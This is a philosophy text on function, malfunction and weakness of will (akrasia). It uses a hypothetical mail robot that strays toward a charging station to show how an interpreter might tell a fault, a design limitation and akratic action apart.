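Cummins's account of function has difficulty with malfunction because a part must be *able* to do something before that can be its function. A heart that can't pump has therefore lost its function rather than failed at it. A defender of Cummins could reply that a weak heart may still pump well enough with drugs, so its ability to pump still explains the body's ability, with drugs, to circulate blood. That is a fair answer for a heart that partly works, but calling the heart *weak* assumes that it ought to manage without drugs, and its role in the body doesn't establish that.

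Millikan adds that clouds help explain how the soil stays moist, yet a cloud that produces no rain isn't broken. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that scientists explaining how bodies and brains work rely on a notion of normal function as well as a minimal one. In the minimal sense, according to Garson, a crushed kneecap that no longer lets the knee extend has changed but not malfunctioned.

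Historical theories have had trouble with malfunction too. Paul Davies objected that a heart without the capacity that selection favoured would no longer belong to the kind that has the function. In *Malfunction defended*, Sullivan-Bissett (2017) accepts that the theories need adjusting and proposes membership conditions that a defective heart can still meet.

### A sundial that nobody made

These standards usually agree, but Cummins describes a case where they differ. When an ancient building collapsed, a fragment of stone fell on a zodiac mosaic and stuck there. The local people have used its shadow to tell the time for centuries. Suppose an earthquake then tilts the stone, so that its shadow shows the wrong time by an hour.

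No designer intended the stone to tell the time, so by that standard nothing has gone wrong. The stone also isn't a copy of earlier sundials, although Millikan could say that the villagers' custom of consulting it has a function, because they passed the custom on for its usefulness. On Cummins's main definition, the stone had the function of showing the time but has lost it. But Cummins allows in a footnote that regular use may give a thing a function, as when someone always sharpens knives on the same stone. By that standard, the villagers can fairly complain that their sundial is wrong.

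We can also go wrong by inferring a thing's function from what it does well. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) discusses Babylonian vessels containing iron and copper, which can produce an electric current. Some people have concluded that the vessels were batteries. On a rival account, they held sacred scrolls, and their makers believed the metals would protect the scrolls from divine terror. If the rival account is right, a vessel's failure to produce a current is not a malfunction.

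The mail robot could raise the same problem. Suppose its engineers fitted a camera to stop it from bumping into people, and the robot later learned by trial and error to use the camera to find its way. The lens then becomes slightly cloudy. The robot still avoids people, but it gets lost. The camera works by the standard of what the engineers intended. Garson, however, thinks that learning can create new functions, much as natural selection does. On his view, if an infant learns that a piercing cry brings its father, the cry gains the function of bringing him. By that standard, the camera has gained a second function, which it no longer performs. Both answers are reasonable, so an interpreter who reports a malfunction should say which standard she is using, especially since the choice may affect whether the engineers owe the owner a new lens.

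### Broken parts, limited designs and unsuitable conditions

A desk lamp is supposed to light up when someone presses the switch, but not at the bottom of a pond. Every standard of this kind assumes normal conditions, which Millikan shows are hard to define. She concludes that, for a mouse, they are something like the conditions in which its ancestors lived when their behaviour helped them survive. They can't be average conditions, because if someone threw every other mouse into outer space, exploding would not become normal behaviour for the one left at home. They can't be the best possible conditions either, because those would include a world without cats. For the robot, the interpreter can look up the normal conditions in the manual.

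Outside those conditions, a system can go badly wrong even when all its parts are working. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, reports that one species of toad learns to avoid a noxious kind of millipede after a single bad experience. But if someone rolls small metal pellets past it, the toad will eat them until it is too heavy to jump. Nothing inside the toad has broken, and its way of choosing food works well in the environment where it evolved.

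The interpreter can tell these possibilities apart by testing another robot of the same model that she knows to be sound. If the second robot takes route A every time under the same conditions, the first probably has a fault, provided that the two have the same goals and have learned the same things. If both sometimes take route B, and the manual covers those conditions, she has found a design limitation. If both go wrong only where the manual advises against using them, the owner has put them in the wrong place. The comparison can mislead her if the whole batch has the same bad part, so she should also check the parts against the drawings.

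Predicting a breakdown requires Dennett's physical stance, so the interpreter also needs facts such as the age of a cable or the temperature of a motor. Prediction is easy when the damage is general and obvious, as when a computer has been flooded. A fault that appears on half the trips past a charging station is much harder to predict, and she will probably notice the pattern before she knows the cause.

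### Whether errors in reasoning are malfunctions

Psychologists have found mistakes that healthy people make again and again, and philosophers have argued about whether to blame the human ability to reason or something that interferes with it. The best-known example comes from the *selection task*. Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed people four cards, each with one half masked. The visible halves showed a circle on the left, no circle on the left, a circle on the right, and no circle on the right. They asked which masks one must remove to find out whether, on these cards, a circle on the left always goes with a circle on the right.

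Only a card with a circle on the left and none on the right would break the rule, so one must unmask the card with a circle on the left and the card with no circle on the right. According to Stich, 5 of 128 university students got this right. If they had tossed a coin for each card, about eight would have. Most of those who got it wrong chose the two cards with visible circles, or only the one with a circle on the left.

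People did just as badly with a rule about vowels and even numbers. They did far better when the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp. In one experiment with envelopes, 22 of 24 people chose correctly, although the logic was the same. (Later researchers found that realistic material does not always help so much.)

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment of this kind could show that people are irrational. He borrowed a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, a speaker's underlying knowledge of her language, and *performance*, what she says. A slip of the tongue doesn't show that she has the grammar wrong. Cohen held that people likewise make mistakes in reasoning because they are inattentive or forget things, while their competence is sound.

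Cohen's argument depends on how we know what good reasoning is. He thought that we start from people's intuitions about which particular inferences are right, then look for the simplest set of principles that accounts for most of them. A psychologist describing people's competence uses the same intuitions and simplifies them in the same way, so the theory of good reasoning and the theory of competence must match. If people had a different competence, they would have different intuitions, and we would have arrived at different principles of good reasoning.

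Stich replies that Cohen assumes everyone has the same competence. French and Korean speakers have different linguistic competences, and research would have to show whether people also differ in how they reason. If they do, Cohen's method produces several sets of principles and no way to choose among them. If each person's principles were right for that person, no inference that came naturally could be stupid. Nor does majority agreement make principles right, since most people probably misjudge statistics in certain predictable ways. Stich suggests that we judge reasoning by the principles that experts accept after careful reflection. On this view, a competence can itself be faulty, and education can improve it.

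For an interpreter, the dispute is about whether such mistakes resemble a malfunction or a design limitation. If Cohen is right, something has kept a sound ability from working, whereas on Stich's view the ability may be working as usual and not be good enough. The stamps give Cohen some support, since most people can make the inference in at least that setting. But these students mostly made the same two mistakes, and lapses of attention should produce more scattered ones.

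Another result is even harder for Cohen to explain. Wason and Johnson-Laird let some people who had picked a single card look under the masks of both relevant cards. These people saw that the card they had left out broke the rule, but many still insisted that they had not needed to see it. By contrast, someone who makes a slip of the tongue usually recognises it when a friend points it out.

I think Stich has the stronger argument. He also suggests that such failings are so common because people apply rules of thumb outside the situations where those rules work, as when they assume that a great event must have had a great cause. That makes many of their mistakes more like the toad's than like those of a damaged brain. The students weren't akratic either, since they didn't judge that they ought to pick other cards.

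### Disorders of decision

Clinical cases are closer to akrasia, because some patients know what they would like to do but don't do it. Kalis and colleagues (2008), in *Weakness of will, akrasia, and the neuropsychiatry of decision making*, compare such patients with Bessie, an imaginary woman who looks forward to a holiday full of interesting activities but spends it on the sofa watching television. They divide decisions into three stages and look for an everyday failure and a clinical symptom at each.

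| Stage | What may go wrong for Bessie | Related symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking of options | Nothing worth doing occurs to her | Apathy |
| Selecting one | She picks a worse option or can't decide | Impulsivity, compulsivity, ambivalence |
| Starting to act | She decides to work in the garden but stays on the sofa | Motor apathy |

Bessie may also have too many options. People with mania can have so many ideas that they never settle on one, and she might have a mild version of this problem.

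Some clinical evidence links problems at a particular stage to damage in particular parts of the brain. People with injuries to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, take much longer to make decisions. Some patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes struggle with loosely defined problems although their intelligence and memory are intact. There is less research on the first stage, thinking of options. One study asked people with schizophrenia questions such as what they would do if the lights and the television went off together, and found that they struggled to come up with solutions. But Kalis and colleagues admit that the evidence for a specific failure to think of options is only indirect.

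They conclude that the difference between ordinary weakness and disorder is one of degree. People with mild impulsivity misjudge risks in some of the same ways as patients. Most akratic people have no diagnosis, mainly because their lapses do not seriously disrupt their lives, though some might meet the criteria for one. Philosophers tend to distinguish akrasia from compulsion on the grounds that only akratic behaviour is free, but psychiatrists do not generally assume that their patients' behaviour is unfree.

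The comparison can help a clinician decide where to look, but it does not show that Bessie's holiday was a malfunction. Kalis and colleagues call a decision dysfunctional when it conflicts with the person's own values, which is a weaker claim than that some part of her has failed. A brain scan would not settle the matter either, because ordinary impatience also has causes in the brain, and finding a cause does not establish a fault. In one experiment, volunteers chose between a smaller gift certificate and a larger one that they would receive at least two weeks later. Parts of the limbic system, which is involved in emotion, were more active when the smaller reward was available immediately.

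The disruption a condition causes in someone's life is also a poor guide to whether anything has malfunctioned. Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, for example, can make it hard to hold back an action. Garson holds that whether it is a dysfunction or a different way of thinking depends on how it evolved, not on what society finds convenient. A clinician may have good reason to treat it whether or not it is a dysfunction.

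Not every case in the table is akrasia, either. If Bessie can't think of anything worth doing, she judges no alternative better than television, so one of Davidson's conditions for akrasia isn't met. The clearest case of akrasia is the last, in which she has decided on the garden, still thinks it best, and stays where she is. A patient with damage to the brain areas that start movements may look the same to an observer. Telling them apart would require finding out whether Bessie gets up when someone offers her a good enough reason.

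### What the mail robot's record can show

The mail robot took route B on 6 of its 40 trips, all of them among the 12 on which it could see the charging station. Suppose that it has a random fault that sends it down B on 15% of trips, whatever is in view. The probability of exactly this series of choices is then:

0.15⁶ × 0.85³⁴ ≈ 1 in 22 million

Now suppose that something connected with the station sends it down B half the time when the station is in view, and only 1% of the time otherwise:

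0.5¹² × 0.99²⁸ ≈ 1 in 5,400

Both numbers are small because any particular series of 40 choices is improbable. Only their ratio matters, and the second hypothesis makes the record about 4,000 times as probable as the first does.

That figure overstates the support for the second hypothesis, because the interpreter chose its rates after seeing the data. She also fitted the random fault's rate of 15% to the data (6 out of 40), but the second hypothesis has two rates to adjust instead of one. The earlier comparison of devices and agents avoided this problem by averaging over all possible rates, and gave odds of about 450 to 1 for the same kind of pattern. She also chose the station as the cue after seeing the data. If she had considered 20 equally plausible cues, such as the weather and the weight of the parcel, she should divide the odds by up to 20, which still leaves more than 20 to 1.

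New trials would be better evidence than any such correction. In 20 trips with the station in view and 20 without, a random fault would produce about three trips on B in each group. Under the other hypothesis, there would be about ten when the station is in view and probably none when it isn't.

Even if the second hypothesis fits the record well, it specifies only when the robot takes B. Signals that disrupt the steering, an overlooked desire to charge, or akrasia could each make the robot take B on 50% of trips with the station in view and 1% without it. All three explanations would then give the record exactly the same probability, so another thousand trips under the same conditions would not favour any of them.

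The interpreter has to intervene or look inside. On some trips she could hide the station behind a screen that lets its signals through, and on others leave it in view with its transmitter off. If the robot strays when the station is hidden and transmitting, but not when it is visible and not transmitting, she should suspect interference. She can't be certain, because a robot that wants to charge might also find the station by its signals.

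The robot's log may help. If it shows that the robot selected A on a trip when it took B, the fault lies between the choice and the wheels. If the robot selected B, the steering worked, and she should check what led to the choice, such as a broken gauge that gave a low battery reading.

If she finds a fault, such as a loose wire, she should repair it and run the trials again, because it may have been there on all 40 trips without affecting any of them. If the fault made no difference, the chance that the robot would now take A on 12 trips in a row with the station in view is about 1 in 4,000. If the robot goes on taking B, she still has not explained the departures.

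### Whether a malfunction rules out akrasia

On Pettit's definition, a system can't be both akratic and malfunctioning, since an akratic system must have nothing abnormal about it. But one could also argue that akrasia always involves a malfunction. Suppose that people have a mechanism whose function is to keep their actions in line with their judgements. Whenever someone acts against her better judgement, this mechanism has failed to perform its function.

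A mechanism can fail on a particular occasion without being defective. A normal mating display, for example, can fail to attract a mate. So even if self-control has a function, akrasia doesn't show that any part of the system is defective.

A defect does not always exclude akrasia either. Stich's Smith, who eats the chocolate that will give him hives, may have slept badly and have less self-control than usual. If he could still have put it back, it can be true both that tiredness impaired some process in his brain and that he freely and intentionally ate what he thought he should leave alone, because the first claim is about a part of Smith and the second is about the whole person. Pettit's definition would excuse him if his tiredness counted as abnormal. But if Kalis and colleagues are right that disorder is a matter of degree, it is hard to say how tired he would have to be for that.

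A malfunction rules out akrasia only when it removes something that akrasia requires. If signals from the charging station turn the robot's wheels, the robot does not take route B intentionally. Other faults might erase its judgement that route A is better, or leave it unable to act on that judgement. A fault that only makes route A harder to stick to does none of these things. An interpreter who finds such a fault may have good reason both to repair the robot and to ask it why it gave in.

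## Testing for akrasia

Suppose the interpreter has checked the mail robot's steering, gauges and camera and found nothing wrong, but the robot still takes route B on about half the trips when it can see the charging station. It was akratic on those trips only if it judged route A to be better while it was turning onto B. The interpreter cannot tell from the turn alone whether it made that judgment.

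### Why choices alone never show akrasia

Economists often define preference by choice, so that preferring B to A just means choosing B when both are available. Suppose we also treat a system's judgement about which option is better as nothing more than its preference. Then:

1. Both routes are open and the robot takes B.
2. Preferring B just means choosing it, so the robot prefers B to A.
3. Its judgement just is its preference, so it judges B to be better than A.
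4. It has therefore not acted against its judgement.

If a system has a single ranking and we read that ranking off its choices, the system cannot be akratic, whatever it does. This follows from the definitions, so it isn't evidence about how people or robots behave.

Heinzelmann makes the same point about economic models in Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* (2019), a discussion among six researchers. In those models, choice, preference and value match by definition. A diner might order dessert while telling her friends that she would prefer a good night's sleep, which the dessert will ruin. Under such a model, she must be either ordering half-heartedly or not meaning what she tells her friends.

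Akrasia is possible only if something other than the choice determines what the system judges best. To find out what people judge best, we rely on what they say, what they advise others to do and what they later regret. The robot could provide similar evidence. For example, if it advises a second robot with the same battery level and the same kind of parcel to take route A while taking route B itself, it has expressed a judgment that conflicts with its own choice.

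The verdict also has to cover everything the robot cares about. The interpreter's original values for the routes, 7 for A and 4 for B, left out charging. If the robot went against a verdict that left out charging, it would be like Julie, who went against her judgement about price when she chose Paris. So suppose from now on that the robot wants to charge when its battery is low and values a charge at 2. Route B is then worth 6, and A is still better at 7.

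### Socrates and Hare: the judgement was not fully held

Plato's Socrates held that nobody who believes a better course of action is open to him will continue with a worse one. The twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare reached much the same conclusion by considering the purpose of such judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a judgement like "I ought to take route A" is meant to guide conduct, and can do so only if it answers the question "What shall I do?" Only a command to oneself, "Let me take A", answers that question, and sincerely accepting a command means obeying it if one can. So anyone who takes B when she could have taken A does not really judge that she ought to take A.

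Hare explained apparent counterexamples in two ways. Some people cannot do what they judge best, like Medea, whom he considered helpless against her emotions. Others use "ought" in an "inverted-commas" sense, to mean only that most people, or the accepted authorities, would say they ought to. An observer who takes this "ought" as the speaker's own judgment makes a mistaken ascription, and could make the same mistake about a robot that displays "A recommended" only because its manual recommends A.

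Such cases certainly exist, but they do not seem to be the only ones. J. L. Austin described taking two portions of an ice-cream bombe, without snatching or gobbling, at a college dinner where there was one for each person. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he wrote. He was hardly helpless, and he need not have been paying lip service to other people's principles.

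A judgement about what is best can have the function of guiding conduct and sometimes fail to guide it, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood and sometimes fails to pump it. That would explain both why akrasia is puzzling and why it happens. This position lies between Hare's view and the only alternative he saw, which was to treat "this is the best thing to do" like "this is the roundest stone here". Nobody is puzzled when someone knows which stone is roundest and picks up another.

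A more recent way to deny that someone held the judgement is to say that they changed their mind. On the Brains Blog, Neil Levy describes Nessa, who takes herself to judge that she ought to work on a paper tonight but watches Netflix instead. She may be wrong about what she judges, since people often find out what they think by noticing what they are inclined to say. Or she may have sincerely judged that she should work, then changed her mind.

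Levy suggests a mechanism for the change. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that the brain's dopamine signal spikes at an unexpected reward, or an unexpected sign that one is coming, but not when an expected reward arrives. A tempting cue therefore registers as a sign that the world is better than predicted. The brain works to reduce such prediction errors, and it can do so by revising the judgement, so that the person thinks she ought to take the reward. Levy developed this account for drug addiction and calls its extension to ordinary temptation speculative. But the account fits the mail robot's record well, because the robot took B only when it could see the station. A shift in judgement at the sight of the station would produce the same 40 choices as akrasia.

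In *Akrasia and Irrationality*, Tenenbaum asks why we should ever trust a person's professed judgement over her behaviour, and answers with the case of a divorce lawyer. A famous client has told the lawyer risqué stories about her marriage. The lawyer knows that repeating them would be unfair to the client and could end the lawyer's career, and has often resisted the temptation. At a party where everyone is gossiping, the lawyer tells one of the stories and immediately regrets it.

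To deny that this was akrasia, we would have to say that the lawyer gave up a stable and well-founded judgement for reasons the lawyer could easily see were bad, then returned to it a moment later, without learning anything new either time. Tenenbaum points out that this would be at least as irrational as akrasia, so the principle of charity gives us no reason to prefer this explanation, which is also more complicated.

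This is a good reason to presume akrasia when a judgement has been stable and well founded. It does not refute Levy, though, because a cue can trigger an unreasonable shift in judgement. The dispute is about what happened during the lapse, and Tenenbaum's evidence comes from before and after it.

### Watson: the agent could not resist

Gary Watson argued in 1977 that a person can act against her judgement, but only when she cannot resist the desire to do so. Suppose a woman judges that she should stop after one drink, then has another. If she chose not to resist, she evidently decided that resisting was not worth the effort, so she changed her judgement. If she tried too little because she misjudged how much effort she needed, her fault was the misjudgement rather than weakness. The remaining explanation is that she could not resist.

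This brings akrasia very close to compulsion. *Weakness and compulsion* explains that Watson thought akratic people lack control in the same sense as compulsive people but are still responsible. According to *Resisting 'Weakness of the Will'* (Levy, 2011), Watson's distinction is normative, since we call people weak when they *ought* to have been able to resist the desires that overcame them. The drinker is weak if most people with a normal upbringing would have developed enough self-control to stop. This standard is hard to apply to the mail robot, because nobody has settled which desires it ought to be able to resist.

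Watson infers too quickly that the drinker could not resist from the fact that she did not. Michael Smith replied that people can have a capacity and fail to use it. Someone who forgets a colleague's name while introducing him still had the capacity to remember it, since she does so on nearly every similar occasion. Similarly, if the drinker usually stops after one drink when she is just as tempted, that is evidence that she could have stopped this time.

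Alfred Mele looked for ways a person could resist a temptation while feeling it. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* describes his example of Ian, who wants to keep watching television more than he wants to paint the shed. Ian can still tell himself to get up and paint it. Giving the order is much easier than getting up, and he may then obey out of habit or begin to think about how pleased his wife will be. In *How is Willpower Possible?*, Sripada (2012) argues that accounts like Mele's allow too little self-control, because people can hold out for much longer than a single order would explain. Mike, for example, is afraid of the Labrador sniffing his feet, but he stays in his seat for several minutes while wanting to run.

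The philosopher Julia Haas denies that people can act against their strongest desire while it remains the strongest. On her view, desires compete until one wins, and barring accidents the person acts on the winner. But she agrees that people can control *very strong* desires by influencing the competition. We can therefore call a desire resistible if the agent could have done something, such as looking away or thinking about the consequences, that would have made another desire win. The agent need not have been able to overpower a desire that had already won.

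Gorman (2023), in *What is the difference between weakness of will and compulsion?*, offers a different distinction. A person acts compulsively when she acts on a desire in order to get rid of it, rather than because she approves of what it is a desire for. If the mail robot has a low-battery alarm, an interpreter could test this by letting it choose between charging and pressing a button that silences the alarm without charging the battery. If the robot is just as ready to press the button, it was trying to stop the alarm, and the trips on B look more like compulsion.

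### Davidson: the agent judged one thing best and did another

Davidson thought that akrasia was real, and that philosophers had denied it because they accepted two plausible principles that seemed to rule it out. Stated for the robot's two routes, the three claims he wanted to reconcile are:

- **P1:** If an agent wants to take A more than B, and believes it is free to take either, then it will intentionally take A if it intentionally takes either.
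- **P2:** If an agent judges that it would be better to take A than B, then it wants to take A more than B.
- **P3:** There are akratic actions.

Suppose the robot judges route A better than route B. By P2 it wants to take A more, and by P1 it will take A if it intentionally takes either route. It can't then intentionally take B, so P3 seems to be false.

Davidson's solution depends on the phrase "all things considered". When people deliberate, they begin with judgements that are relative to particular reasons. A person may judge, without contradiction, that A is better in light of its reliability and that B is better in light of its low cost. Eventually she may judge that A is better in light of *all* the reasons she thinks relevant, but that too is a judgement about what the reasons support. She has not yet judged unconditionally that A is better.

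The akratic person judges that A is better relative to all her reasons, but judges unconditionally that B is better. She acts on the unconditional judgement, which is the kind P2 is about. In MIT OpenCourseWare's example, she bases that judgement on how delicious the cake is and leaves out its effect on her health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to Hercule Poirot, who may think that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it.

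Davidson considers her irrational, though she has not contradicted herself, because she has broken what he calls the *principle of continence*. This principle requires an agent to do what it judges best on the basis of all the relevant reasons available to it. She has a reason for eating the cake but, in her own judgment, no adequate reason for eating it rather than leaving it alone.

Davidson later tried to explain how people can break a principle they accept. The man who returned to the park wanted to move the branch, but he had already weighed that desire as a reason and judged that it did not justify the trip. The desire also caused him to ignore the principle of continence, though it was not a reason to ignore it. Similarly, if someone grows a beautiful flower to lure you into her garden, her desire causes you to want to come in, but it is not your reason for wanting to. Davidson proposed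 that something like this happens within one person, whose mind has "two semi-autonomous departments", each with its own supporting beliefs and desires.

Michael Bratman's example of Sam is the main difficulty for Davidson's solution. Sam is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine, though he has to be up early with a clear head. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he does not: "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Unlike Poirot, he seems to have made up his mind. But on Davidson's view, Sam must have judged unconditionally that drinking was better, because he is drinking. Davidson allows for more cases of akrasia than Hare does, but like Hare he holds that there is one kind of judgement nobody can freely act against.

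*Acting against your better judgement* (2020) tries to repair the account by treating the better judgement as an unconditional judgement about what is desirable from a perspective that the person thinks is the right one to have. Sam can then reach a firm verdict from that perspective while drinking still seems desirable to him. This is closer to what Sam says, and it lets an interpreter call someone akratic without first finding signs of hesitation.

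The principle of continence also implies that every akratic act is irrational, which Nomy Arpaly denies. In her example, Emily has always thought she should get a PhD in chemistry, and she discounts her growing sadness and restlessness whenever she reconsiders. Emily is not suited to the subject, and if she quits on impulse, she does what she has most reason to do. One can reply that Emily's reasoning was still defective, because she ignored her own conclusion. Either way, a good result does not rule out akrasia. If the mail robot's battery would have died on route A, the robot was lucky to take B, but it may still have acted against its judgement.

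### When a value has more force than weight

In *Practical Unreason* (1993), Philip Pettit and Michael Smith explain akrasia without Davidson's two kinds of judgement. Each thing an agent values has a *weight*, which is how much it counts when the agent works out what to do, and a *force*, which is how strongly it makes the agent want to act. Practical reason works properly when force matches weight. When they don't match, an agent can deliberate perfectly and still most want to do something other than what its deliberation supports.

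Suppose that charging has a weight of 2 for the mail robot but a force of 5, and that force matches weight for everything else.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery, less travel costs | 7 | 4 |
| Total, counting charging by its weight | 7 | 6 |
| Total, counting charging by its force | 7 | 9 |

The robot judges that A is better but takes B. The interpreter can test whether its judgement and behaviour really differ by changing the value of the parcel. If charging is worth 2, A is better for any parcel worth more than 7.5. If charging is worth 5, A is better only for parcels worth more than 15. If the robot judges by the first value of charging and acts by the second, the interpreter should find that it advises other robots in its position to take A whenever the parcel is worth more than 7.5, but takes A itself only when the parcel is worth more than 15. An ordinary parcel, worth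 10, falls between the two thresholds. If she found the same threshold in its advice and its behaviour, she would have no evidence of a gap between its judgement and its action.

Pettit and Smith use the idea to explain several failures that philosophers often discuss separately. In both weakness of will and compulsion, a value has more force than its weight justifies, but only the weak-willed agent could have brought the two into line. *Wantonness* is Harry Frankfurt's term for acting on one's desires without caring which of them moves one. A wanton creature's desires have force, but no weighing controls them. A robot that simply acted on its strongest desire would be wanton rather than akratic.

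A value can also have too little force. Tenenbaum discusses *accidie*, in which someone recognises that there is something valuable he ought to do but does nothing. A depressed man may know that he could go to work and support his family, yet stay in bed without being tempted by anything else.

Pettit and Smith reject theories on which all these failures result from ignorance, error, inattention or bad logic. On those theories the agent is mistaken about what to do, but Sam is not. Rejecting them helps the interpreter, who would otherwise look for a false belief or a faulty calculation that may not exist. Pettit and Smith also reject theories on which the agent has lost its autonomy but has not failed to be rational.

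The account risks making akrasia look too much like compulsion. Mele holds a similar view, that a want can move someone more strongly than her evaluation of its object would justify. Critics object that a person who finds herself doing something that horrifies her seems to be at the mercy of an alien force. This is less of a worry when the gap between evaluation and motivation is small. The robot thinks charging is worth something, and it would still take A with an urgent parcel. But weight and force do not by themselves show whether the agent could have closed the gap, so the interpreter has to investigate that separately.

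### Holton: giving up a resolution too readily

All the accounts so far concern a conflict between what someone does and what she judges best at the time. Richard Holton argued in 1999 that weakness of will is instead giving up a resolution too readily, where a *resolution* is an intention formed to defeat desires that one expects to have later. A man who expects to feel lazy tomorrow may resolve today to run five miles. If he breaks his leg in the morning and doesn't run, nobody would call him weak-willed. If he feels lazy and decides not to run, he is weak-willed on Holton's account, whether or not he still thinks running would be best.

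The two failures can occur separately. The drinker who intends to stay sober and then sincerely changes his mind at the party is weak-willed in Holton's sense but not akratic. Sam is akratic, but he is weak-willed in that sense only if he had resolved not to drink. The mail robot could also show either failure alone. If it resolved each morning to ignore the charging station but rated B above A as soon as the station came into view, it would give up its resolution without acting against its current judgement.

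Tenenbaum doubts that breaking a resolution is irrational in itself. A man with anorexic tendencies resolves never to eat dessert, then reconsiders at the table and decides he should enjoy himself more. Holton can answer that the man reasonably changed his mind, since Holton judges a broken resolution by whether the person should have kept it. Tenenbaum's other example is harder for Holton to answer. A man who has often slipped back into heavy drinking concludes that it is best never to drink. If he then has a beer, his failure seems the same whether he had formed a special intention to defeat temptation or had only made that judgement.

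Radoilska (2012), in *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will*, argues that Holton's phenomenon depends on akrasia, because a broken resolution is usually a failed attempt to deal with akrasia. On Radoilska's account, drawn from Aristotle, an akratic act is always one in a series of similar acts, so nobody can identify it from a single occasion. An interpreter should therefore consider more than one occasion. One trip on route B could have almost any cause, but a robot that repeatedly makes the same kind of trip, and repeatedly tries to stop, is a much better candidate for akrasia.

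Holton had claimed that his account captured how ordinary people talk. May and Holton (2012), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, tested this by asking people about invented cases. Acting against one's judgement and breaking a resolution both made people more inclined to speak of weakness of will, but neither was enough on its own. The moral character of the action also mattered. The paper concedes that Holton should have resisted his earlier view that the traditional account was "straight-out wrong".

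These results are a reason not to use the ordinary phrase to decide between verdicts. If moral disapproval affects who counts as weak-willed, people might apply the phrase to a robot that was late with someone's medicine but not to one that was late with advertising leaflets, even if the same thing had happened inside both. An interpreter should therefore record separately whether the system dropped an earlier resolution and whether it went against a current judgement, since only the second matters for akrasia.

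### Haas: three systems that each work normally

None of this explains how a judgement could lose control of behaviour when nothing is broken. Haas offers an explanation on the Brains Blog that draws on research into how brains and machines learn from rewards. On her account, people have at least three systems for making decisions:

- A hardwired system automatically approaches attractive things and withdraws from unpleasant ones.
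- A habitual system stores how well each action has turned out in familiar situations.
- A deliberative system represents the options and their consequences, like a chess player thinking several moves ahead.

Each system partly evaluates the options and estimates how accurate its evaluation is. The system with the highest expected accuracy then takes control, even if another system predicts a better result. Haas assumes that a person's judgement comes from the deliberative system. Someone can therefore judge that A is better but do B, because her habitual system has been more accurate in similar situations.

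*An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will* (Haas, 2018) uses Davidson's story about lying in bed and realising that he has forgotten to brush his teeth. He judges that it would be better, all things considered, to stay in bed and sleep, but he gets up and brushes them. Brushing at bedtime has nearly always been worthwhile, so the habitual system takes control even though tonight is an exception. No part of him has malfunctioned, and Haas adds that Davidson has no reason to feel compelled, since the habitual system is his own.

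The evidence for separate habitual and deliberative systems comes partly from experiments on rats. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for a reward, then made the reward unpleasant by pairing it with a noxious substance. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing the lever, but rats with more training kept pressing it, apparently out of habit.

Haas explains Austin's ice cream differently. When people think ahead, the hardwired system can discard a whole branch of possibilities because of something striking near its start. In an experiment by Quentin Huys and colleagues, people stopped considering a series of actions if it began with a large loss. Haas suggests that the bombe was so attractive that Austin's hardwired system likewise discarded the options without it. But the experiment concerned losses, and the bombe was a gain. And if Austin was no longer considering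 the alternative, it is unclear whether he still judged it better. Haas replies that he may still have been conscious of options his decision systems had already dropped.

Zina Ward, another contributor to the Brains Blog discussion, imagines setting out for a friend's birthday party and driving to work by mistake. Habit has taken over from deliberation, but the driver is absent-minded rather than weak-willed. So a takeover by habit is not enough for akrasia. The driver must at least be aware of what she is doing and that it goes against her judgement.

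Agnes Moors questions the evidence for habits. Five attempts to produce them in people in the laboratory failed, and an earlier task that seemed to reveal them proved unsuitable. In animals, drug-seeking habits appear only under very specific conditions, such as when no other reward is available. Behaviour that looks like habit may also serve a goal the experimenter has overlooked. For example, people who keep eating under stress when they are full may be trying to relieve the stress. Moors concludes that many supposedly weak-willed people are acting on goals they value more, or think they are more likely to achieve, which would make akrasia a mistaken ascription.

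Haas also expects lapses like Davidson's to disappear after one or two repetitions, because the habitual system learns from bad results. Many people repeat the same lapse for years, so habit can't be the whole explanation. Her account is most useful for showing that a system with no defects could act against its own judgement. It is less certain that people work this way, but an engineer could build a robot that did.

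Chandra Sripada thinks that any account in which judgement and appetite simply compete is incomplete, because a person whose appetite prevails by being stronger seems to have been compelled. Sripada therefore adds a will, which responds to judgement but need not follow it, and which can restrain appetite. A weak-willed person could have used the will to do this but did not. Sripada identifies the will with what psychologists call cognitive control, the ability to override automatic responses. On one theory, the brain continually estimates, outside awareness, whether exercising this control is worth the effort, and its estimate can differ from the person's conscious judgement. An interpreter can therefore look for a means of control that the system had and did not use.

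### A checklist for akrasia

Someone who has ascribed a judgement and a conflicting action to a system can call the action akratic if it meets four conditions:

1. The judgement persists during the act.
2. The act serves a desire of the system's own.
3. The system could have resisted the desire.
4. The system treats the act as a failure.

To find out whether the robot's judgement persists, the interpreter can ask it which route another robot in its position should take. She should ask on trips when its battery is low, once before it leaves, once as it turns onto B and once when it gets back. The answers should depend on whether the robot is akratic, is malfunctioning or has been ascribed the wrong beliefs and desires.

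| Explanation of the trip on B | Before leaving | While turning onto B | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrasia | A | A | A |
| Steering fault | A | A | A |
| Shift in judgement at the sight of the station | A | B | A |
| Charging is worth more to the robot than the interpreter thought | B | B | B |

Asking might make the robot reconsider, so she should ask on only some trips and check whether it takes B less often on those. She must also make sure its advice takes charging into account. If it recommends A only because it considers nothing but deliveries when advising others, it has not given its verdict on what is best overall.

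The interpreter cannot tell akrasia from a steering fault by the answers alone. To count as akratic, the act must also serve one of the robot's desires. The interpreter can check this with the robot's log and the earlier tests for a desire to charge.

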